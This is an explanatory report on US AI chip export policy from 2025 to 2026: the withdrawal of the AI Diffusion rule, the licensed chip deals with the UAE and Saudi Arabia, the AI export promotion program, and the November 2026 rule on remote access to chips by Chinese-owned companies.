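# What followed the repeal of the US AI Diffusion rule: Gulf chip deals, export promotion and replacement controls

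## The Diffusion rule, its withdrawal, and the license requirements that stayed in force

The AI Diffusion rule was a US regulation that would have required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for favored buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officers not to apply it, and promised a replacement. No single rule has replaced it. The original text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and BIS kept enforcing part of it.

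### Why Washington controls AI chips, and how

An export license is BIS's permission for a particular sale. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether a seller needs one depends on the item, destination, buyer and intended use.

The EAR defines advanced AI chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is a chip's operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and high enough relative to the chip's area. Category 4A090.a covers servers and other equipment containing such chips.

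BIS sorts destinations into country groups, and a country can belong to more than one. Group A:5 gets the most favorable treatment. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. When a sale needs a license, BIS reviews the application under a stated policy, often a presumption of approval or denial. A license exception lets the seller skip the application if the sale meets set conditions.

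The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. According to the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the Diffusion rule, BIS had concluded that Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips for weapons design, faster military planning, signals intelligence and mass surveillance. In October 2023 it extended the license requirement to other countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also began to require a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies that were headquartered, or had an ultimate parent headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Much of the later confusion was about this second requirement, which depends on the buyer's ownership rather than its location.

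Those controls were meant to stop even small numbers of chips from reaching hostile buyers, while the Diffusion rule dealt with large numbers of chips going to everyone else. Training the most capable AI models takes very large clusters of chips, so BIS reasoned that controlling where the clusters go would give some control over who can build such models. It pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries with no license requirement. It also worried about theft of model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, because a thief who copies them can send them anywhere.

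### How the January 2025 rule would have worked

The rule began with a license requirement for the whole world and then relaxed it by country.

Eighteen partners faced the fewest restrictions: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there, with parents based there or in the United States, could generally buy chips without a license. They first had to certify, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. The existing near-ban continued for the D:5 countries and Macau.

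Every other country fell into a middle group, for which the rule introduced caps. BIS would presume approval of license applications until the chips licensed to a country from 2025 to 2027 totaled 790,000,000 TPP. It would deny further applications after that.

The cap of 790,000,000 TPP equals roughly 49,900 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The H100's standard data center version performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The law firm Perkins Coie similarly put the cap at about 50,000 high-end chips in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Washington could raise the cap by up to 100%, to nearly 100,000 H100s, for a government that gave it suitable security assurances.

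The country cap was looser than it looks, because several kinds of sale did not count toward it. A buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under a license exception for small orders. Data center operators that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted could buy without individual licenses, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed that their chips would not count against the host country's cap.

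Approval as an operator came in two forms:

- A "universal" approval was open to companies from the United States and the eighteen partners, and let them build data centers anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the favored countries, and no more than 7% in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
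- A "national" approval was open to companies from the middle group as well. It carried a limit per company and per country that rose from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5,064,000,000 in 2027 (about 320,000).

By 2027, one vetted company could have held more than six times the cap for the country it operated in. BIS set the national limits about twelve months behind its estimate of the cluster size the most advanced models would need. To be approved, a company had to pass an intensive review and meet requirements for physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chains.

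The rule's last part required a license to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. BIS would presume denial outside the eighteen partners, although companies based in the favored countries could keep weights in most of the world if they met security conditions. Open models were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best open one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. The rule put no new restriction on foreign customers' use of the most advanced models over the internet. According to the law firm Steptoe, in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

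### The objections and the defense

Industry and US partners and allies protested against the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The list of eighteen partly explains the allies' objections. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, and left Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, in the same group as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

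The cap also took no account of a country's size. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's analysis, remarked on the use of one allocation across the board. India, with over a billion people, would have had the same starting allowance as Iceland. A broader complaint concerned the reach of the thing. What had been a line around China and a few other countries had become, in the description of CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a "sweeping, interventionist framework" that governed who could buy chips, how many, where they could run them and under what security. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank. It also credited the rule with trying to balance aims that compete.)

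BIS had anticipated some of this in the rule's preamble. It argued that even a sale to a reliable buyer in an allied country carries some risk of diversion to someone who could not lawfully have received the chips, and that only a worldwide requirement would let the government see where chips went and attach conditions. BIS also accepted that the benefits of AI depend on foreign companies getting large quantities of chips, and that American developers might need to build abroad to keep their lead. It offered the exceptions, the vetted operators and the three-year schedule of limits as its answer.

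That is a fair answer to the charge that the rule would severely restrict trade, at least for small buyers and American cloud companies. It is a much weaker answer for a Polish or Indian company that wanted its own large cluster, and it does not address the objection of a government that resented its place on the list.

### The announcement of May 13, 2025

The Trump administration sided with the critics. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the requirements would have stifled American innovation with new burdens and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation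 to formalize the rescission and issue a replacement "in the future", but gave no date for either.

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day.

The first warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, naming certain Huawei Ascend models. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) identifies the warning's legal basis as General Prohibition 10, the part of the EAR that forbids dealing in an item while knowing it is tied to a violation. A chip made in China with American technology can fall under the EAR. If its maker lacked a required license, a company that buys or uses the chip may be breaking US law too.

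The second dealt with diversion. It listed warning signs in how a customer behaves or how a transaction is structured, and recommended checks for exporters to make before shipping.

The third was a policy statement on training AI for restricted parties. It relied on the "catch-all" controls in part 744 of the EAR, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). These controls can require a license for a sale that would not otherwise need one, because of what the seller knows about the end use. BIS was concerned that models trained for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that BIS might put a foreign company that did such training on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties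 subject to special license requirements, even if the company had committed no violation.

None of the three limited how many chips a country or company could buy. Warnings about what sellers and users ought to know had replaced the earlier caps.

### A rule on the books that BIS enforced in part

The Diffusion rule formally took effect on January 13, 2025, with only the duty to comply postponed until May, so its changes were already in the EAR when Kessler gave his instruction. They stayed there because a press release cannot amend a regulation.

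Besides adding new license requirements, the Diffusion rule moved an old one. The 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese or other D:5 parents had its own section, § 744.23. The Diffusion rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the new worldwide requirement in § 742.6. An exporter reading the May 2025 announcement could therefore wonder whether BIS had suspended the old requirement along with the new one. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes this uncertainty among exporters.

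On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review that it said would rescind parts of the Diffusion rule. By mid-March it had withdrawn the draft, as the blog Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was legally a "rule". In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12, GAO concluded that it was. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a rule to Congress before the rule can take effect, and Commerce had not submitted this one. GAO's conclusion did not extend to the planned rescission, because Commerce had not yet carried it out.

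The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion rule remained legally in effect regardless of whether BIS enforced it. It noted that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. In principle, a sale made without a license in 2026 could still lead to a case in 2031, though the seller could argue that it had relied on BIS's announcement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept to its policy but answered the question about Chinese-owned buyers. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States because it predated the Diffusion rule. Legitimate data center operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". On June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement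 of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered servers and other products containing the chips, as well as the chips themselves.

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule published in the Federal Register in July 2026, contains the fullest statement of the policy. BIS acknowledged in the rule that the EAR specified a worldwide license requirement, but said it was enforcing that requirement in only two cases. The first was for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6 (another group of favored countries). The second was for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operate. The same rule moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5 but kept a license requirement there for all but approved buyers.

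Three buyers show how this worked in the summer of 2026.

A Saudi company still needed a license because Saudi Arabia is in group D:4. That requirement dated from 2023, and BIS had never stopped enforcing it. The withdrawal removed the national cap, so the number of chips the company could get now depended on how many BIS was willing to license.

A Malaysian cloud company with Malaysian owners could buy without one. Malaysia is in none of the three D groups. The written regulation required a license for the sale, but BIS did not enforce it, and the seller had only to watch for the forbidden uses and users in part 744. (A new rule of November 2026 has since imposed a license requirement on Malaysia.)

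A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a license even if it was next door to the cloud company, and BIS's policy was to presume denial. In the November rule, BIS took up the separate question of whether the subsidiary could rent computing power from the cloud company instead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, formally rescinds the Diffusion rule's regulations. According to Morrison Foerster, it removes most of the old text, including the control on model weights, and restores the earlier license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 as standalone requirements. It keeps a license exception for companies that make or develop chips and related equipment, as well as the worldwide reach of the provision that brings foreign-made chips under the EAR when they depend on American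 technology.

BIS wrote in the November rule that the Diffusion rule "has never been enforced", which is true of the caps and the other new requirements. But for a year and a half, a paragraph from the Diffusion rule also contained the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad, and BIS had told exporters in May that they must obey that requirement.

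## The chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

On May 15, 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the Diffusion rule, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The rule would have limited the UAE by formula to about 50,000 H100s, not counting chips brought in by vetted operators and small buyers. Instead, the two governments negotiated how many chips the UAE could get, and the United States reached a similar understanding with Saudi Arabia. The United States had considerable leverage because both countries were in group D:4 and sellers needed a license to ship advanced chips to either.

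### The Abu Dhabi campus

The campus is part of the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the site would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of electrical capacity. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build it and run it with American firms. The two governments reserved the computing power for "US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The UAE promised to prevent diversion, and both governments agreed to tighten checks on customers' identities.

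In return, the UAE offered to invest in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions a commitment to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, but gives no amount. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced Emirati investment in Stargate, the American data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The UAE had earlier pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

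The first fifth of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of data centers, estimates that the finished cluster will have the computing power of about 2 million H100s, with G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. That is about 40 times the Diffusion rule's country cap and about six times what the rule would have let one vetted "national" operator hold in a country in 2027, so G42 could not have owned the whole cluster under those limits.

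*American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats that opposes the deals, describes a preliminary agreement of May 2025 that would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which 100,000 (20%) would go to G42. These figures come from press reports. A June 2025 Reuters story cited in the report described the campus deal as far from final.

### The first approvals and the first chips

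Commerce did not announce an approval for G42 until six months later, on November 19, 2025, when it authorized exports to both G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both companies may buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)".

The statement does not include the word "each", so it could mean 35,000 chips per company or 35,000 between them. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025), a Bloomberg report based on an emailed statement from Commerce, gives the figure as 35,000 each. The Senate Democrats also count 35,000 for G42 alone. Commerce therefore probably meant 35,000 each, or 70,000 in total. G42's 35,000 is about a third of its reported yearly share.

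The word "equivalent" presumably lets the companies use the allowance for other chips with similar total computing power. G42 said the approval would support its work with Nvidia's competitors AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras. Commerce attached security and reporting requirements to both approvals and said BIS would monitor compliance.

In May 2026, a year after the unveiling, the Emirati ambassador in Washington confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* repeats his statement but does not give the number of chips in the batch.

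The opening date of Stargate UAE's first phase slipped. OpenAI had expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In December 2025, the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, promised them for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the target was the end of the year.

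On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI listed 0 megawatts as running and projected 200 for December. Its newest satellite image of the site was a year old, which weakens the zero as evidence that nothing was running. It estimated the December date partly by comparing the two buildings with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was itself more than a year late.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

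On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 and added it to A:5. For missile-related items, satellites and much else, the change opened up license exceptions. AI chips were a separate matter. Under BIS's enforcement policy, a country that made this move would ordinarily have escaped the license requirement. BIS kept it for the UAE, and then exempted the buyers on a new list. The version in the Federal Register names:

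- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The exemption applies only when the final recipient and every end user are on the list. If G42 bought servers for an unlisted Emirati bank to run in the bank's own building, the seller would still need a license. Being on the list also does not override the catch-all controls. Other companies can ask to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

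MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment company, got only a statement that BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications involving it. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that this statement is in the rule's introduction, not in the regulation. MGX's suppliers still have to apply for a license for each transaction.

G42 and Core42 are on the list only temporarily. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that the two must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, or apply again. The regulation itself does not mention ownership and ends their authorization on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Read literally, it would require BIS to give notice for the authorization to continue, even if G42 had met the condition.

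The condition's meaning is also unclear because, as Morgan Lewis notes, the rule does not define it. It could refer to where a company is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns most of its shares. Having some American shareholders is evidently not enough, since Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and the investment firm Silver Lake also holds a stake.

G42 has been looking for a way to comply. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report that by September executives had held exploratory discussions about selling a majority stake to American companies, with a new US-based vehicle as another option. They had made no final decision, and G42 declined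 to comment.

### Humain's plans and licenses

Saudi Arabia did not get a rule of this kind, so Humain's suppliers continued to need licenses.

Humain launched in May 2025 and signed agreements with Nvidia and AMD that year. Its largest announcements came during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, Fortune, 2026). Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would build a 500-megawatt data center with Humain, using Nvidia chips. On November 19, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Within hours, the US Commerce Department authorized less than 6% of that number.

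In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller plan for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. Deployment would begin in the fourth quarter of 2026, and the large installations would start in mid-2027. An unnamed American customer would take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

The 2025 authorization would cover 27,000 chips by number, but Commerce measured the allowance in GB300 equivalents. The chips that Humain installs in mid-2027 may be more powerful than GB300s, in which case each would use up more of the allowance.

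Jensen Huang, who had personal relationships with Gulf leaders, stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, adding some uncertainty to the deals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that the deals would lose their main driver in Huang, but that they rest on agreements between governments and their direction would not change.

### How much is announced, licensed and installed

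Announcements usually state capacity in megawatts, while licenses specify a number of chips, so comparing them requires a conversion. Humain's October plan for 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts works out to roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip.

At that ratio, 35,000 chips would draw about 109 megawatts, or 11% of a 1-gigawatt cluster. They would fill a little over half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, and the remaining chips would have to come from other buyers' licenses or from license-free purchases under the July rule. Humain's 600,000 chips would draw about 1.9 gigawatts, which is also the capacity Humain wants by 2030, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. The full Abu Dhabi campus would need about 1.6 million chips, or a little over three years of the reported Emirati quota.

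These are estimates of scale only. The ratio varies with chip generation and with how much cooling and networking power a company includes in its total.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE; reported quota of 500,000 chips a year | Humain's plan to buy 600,000 chips; 500 MW data center with xAI; about 27,000 chips and 84 MW from late 2026 |
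| Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 in November 2025; license-free purchases for listed buyers since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain in November 2025 |
| Delivered or installed | A first batch of Nvidia chips by May 2026, size undisclosed; 0 MW running in Epoch AI's listing of November 18, 2026 | Humain has data centers in operation, but its October 2026 plan concerns chips still to come |

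Since July 2026, the license figures have been a poor guide to how many chips can go to the UAE. G42, Core42 and the eight American companies can buy chips without applying for a license, and the July rule does not cap their purchases.

### The dispute over the deals

Critics of the deals worry most about China. A Chinese company could obtain chips shipped on from Abu Dhabi, or rent chips located there over the internet.

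The fear of diversion draws on G42's past dealings with China. The Senate Democrats cite press reports that the company built its infrastructure with Huawei and other Chinese partners, that it moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm instead of giving them up as it was supposed to, and that American intelligence officials had caught it supplying technology that improved China's missiles. Much of this comes from unnamed officials, and the Democrats' report is partisan. G42's defenders reply that the company has changed. It removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in 2024, and the investment came with a binding agreement on security and export controls. Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. A few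 large, known data centers are easier to inspect than a chain of resellers, so physical diversion is the easier of the two risks to manage.

Chip rental is harder to detect. In 2025 Commerce tried to address it by reserving the campus for American and approved cloud companies, but those companies have their own customers. G42 has since begun piloting a monitoring system for its clusters, which it calls a common operating picture. According to the UAE Embassy, the system tracks every workload cryptographically and lets American officials see in real time who is using the chips. If it works as described, it would address much of the concern about rental on G42's own clusters. However, Helberg called the system voluntary, and the embassy's account is meant to promote the partnership.

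The legal backing was weak when BIS issued the July rule. The law firm Covington read BIS's May 2025 policy on training models for Chinese companies as requiring a license only if the supplier had reason to know of a weapons or military-intelligence use. On that reading, an Emirati data center could have trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer without triggering the control, although it might have breached the conditions of its own license. BIS addressed rental more directly in November 2026. The question may matter more in Saudi Arabia, which, according to Semafor, relies heavily on American technology but has kept warmer ties to Chinese firms.

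Another worry is that the Gulf will host computing capacity that the United States would otherwise have had. The Diffusion rule would have required vetted American operators to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home, but no equivalent was announced for the Gulf deals. The UAE's promise of matching investments in the United States is meant to address this. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, a Stargate UAE partner, has praised Gulf investors' readiness to "reinvest dollar for dollar" in American construction. Such investment would address the worry well if American builders are short of money, but less well if they are short of chips or electricity. Without a published amount or schedule, outsiders also cannot check whether the UAE is keeping its promise.

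War has since cast doubt on the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to build data centers. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

By September the Emirati authorities were revising the campus plan, six people told Reuters. They would probably spread the later phases across the country, possibly with some facilities underground, and were adding missile and drone interceptors to the design. The sources expected the first phase to continue at the existing site with more protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Humain also says its building program is on schedule, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). Even if both companies are right about their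 current construction, later construction could cost them more. Dispersing the Emirati campus would also mean more sites to monitor for chip diversion.

The last objection concerns President Trump's family. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. The Senate Democrats say that he owns and controls MGX as well. Relying largely on The Wall Street Journal, they report that four days before the January 2025 inauguration, a company associated with him agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front. In May 2025, the month of the campus announcement, World Liberty said that MGX would use USD1, World Liberty's digital dollar, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. G42's chief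 executive and general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

The Democrats see a possible "pay to play" scheme. When members of Congress raised the purchase at the February hearing, Helberg answered that they were wrong to assume the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, since the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct.

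Humain's approval offers some support for Helberg's view, since it came on the same day as G42's and covered the same number of chips. But only the UAE later received license-free purchases and a promise of favorable treatment that named MGX. BIS attributes the UAE's new status to its military partnership with the United States, a reason that is plausible and would be hard to disprove. Whatever the motive, if the reporting is accurate, the president's family took money from a man whose companies needed the administration's permission to buy chips.

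## The export promotion program and the Commerce Department's new license rules

Washington negotiated the Gulf agreements one government at a time. In July 2025 the Trump administration adopted a more general policy of helping American companies sell AI to most of the world while watching more closely for chips that ended up in China. An export promotion program followed within months, but BIS did not issue its main new rule until November 2026. That rule imposed license requirements on five countries that had been buying chips freely.

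### The Action Plan and the export order

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It recommends offering the full range of American AI products, from chips to applications, to any country willing to join an American-led AI alliance. The plan warns that these countries would turn to US rivals if the United States failed to meet their demand for AI products.

The plan's enforcement passages are more tentative. They recommend that Commerce work with the intelligence agencies to find out where diversion is happening, then step up inspections in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no export control officer. They also ask agencies to "explore" location verification, meaning features that would let someone check which country a chip is in. (Bills in Congress would make such checks a legal duty.)

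On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". It told Commerce to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days and invite proposals from consortia led by industry. Each proposal has to offer a full package with five parts:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking, with a statement of how much of this comes from American factories
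- systems for preparing and labeling data
- AI models
- security measures for those models
- applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

A consortium also has to name its target countries, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help it wants. The commerce secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the White House science office. The selected proposals become "priority AI export packages".

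Priority packages get first access to federal financing and diplomatic support. A group chaired by the secretary of state coordinates this support. The Export-Import Bank can lend to foreign buyers or guarantee their loans. The International Development Finance Corporation can invest in a project or insure it against political risk, and the Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies. The State Department works on foreign regulations and trade barriers that would hinder a sale.

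The order requires every package to comply with export controls, so a consortium equipping Saudi hospitals could win priority status and an American loan but still have to wait for BIS to license the chips.

Commerce opened the program in October 2025 by asking companies how it should define a full package and organize the consortia. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House added a "national champions" initiative to bring partner countries' own AI companies into the American packages.

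### Whether exports create reliance

The main argument for export promotion is that countries that adopt American chips will find it hard to switch. A country that builds its data centers around Nvidia chips also trains its engineers on Nvidia's software, so moving to Huawei later would mean rewriting code and retraining people. Foreign sales also help pay for the next generation of American chips, and Washington can attach security conditions to them, as it did in the Gulf.

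The urgency of promoting American chip exports depends on whether China could fill the orders instead. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. If he was right, a country that could not get American chips in 2025 would mostly have gone without. Chinese output may grow, however, and a buyer planning a data center for 2030 will take that into account.

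American hardware does not tie a country to American models either, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models and anyone can run those on Nvidia chips. Selling all the layers together is meant to address this, but a buyer who wants only the chips can order them without joining a package.

A government that relies on American technology to run its public services also has to consider what happens if Washington changes the terms. The national champions initiative offers such governments a share of the business, but not control over supply. The Diffusion rule had already shown how quickly a country's access could change, and BIS's next major rule showed this again.

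### The worldwide draft that BIS withdrew

In early 2026 the administration was considering a policy much closer to a replacement for the Diffusion rule. Reuters reported in March that officials were discussing a draft that would again require approval for chip exports worldwide, with heavier conditions for larger orders. For 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government might have had to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees. That requirement would have extended the kind of bargain made with the UAE to other large buyers.

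This was probably the draft that BIS had withdrawn from White House review by mid-March. BIS never published it, so press accounts are the only source for its contents.

By August the plan had shrunk to what Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called a "cut-down AI diffusion rule", which the article said industry might see as early as September. Also in August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented chips overseas. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

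### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

While the worldwide draft was still in preparation, BIS loosened a control on chip exports to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell data center chips are too powerful.

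The conditions protect American buyers first. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States, allowing for normal lead times, or use up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. According to the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume shipped for use in the United States. For example, if American customers had received 400,000 H200s, China and Macau together could get at most 200,000. The limit applies to each product separately, so a chip designed only for China, with no American sales, would have an allowance of zero.

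The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. BIS was therefore already concerned about rental in January, but the rule covered only chips it had licensed to China. It did not apply to a Chinese company renting from a data center in Malaysia or Norway.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, as a recent executive order requires.

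BIS (2026) described the rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The rule contains two separate license requirements, and it is easy to run them together.

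A seller needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a unit. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting one Chinese customer's cluster between two linked data centers.

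This requirement applies based on where the customer is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it covers data centers "wherever located". Press accounts differ on this point. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes restrictions on data centers located in countries under US arms embargoes, but such a rule would have almost no effect, since chips for those countries already needed licenses.

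Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, had used the chips through a Norwegian data center of the British company Nscale. The contract was with ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary, which accounted for 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue. Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 2,000 total about 72,000,000, six times the threshold. Norway is not under an arms embargo and was one of the Diffusion rule's eighteen favored partners, but under the November rule an arrangement of that size needs a license unless an exemption applies.

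The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A company like ByteDance runs recommenders and also develops large AI models, so a data center operator may find it hard to tell which of the two the chips are being used for.

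BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting outright, although BIS may refuse most applications in practice. As written, the policy is more lenient than the one for selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, where BIS presumes denial.

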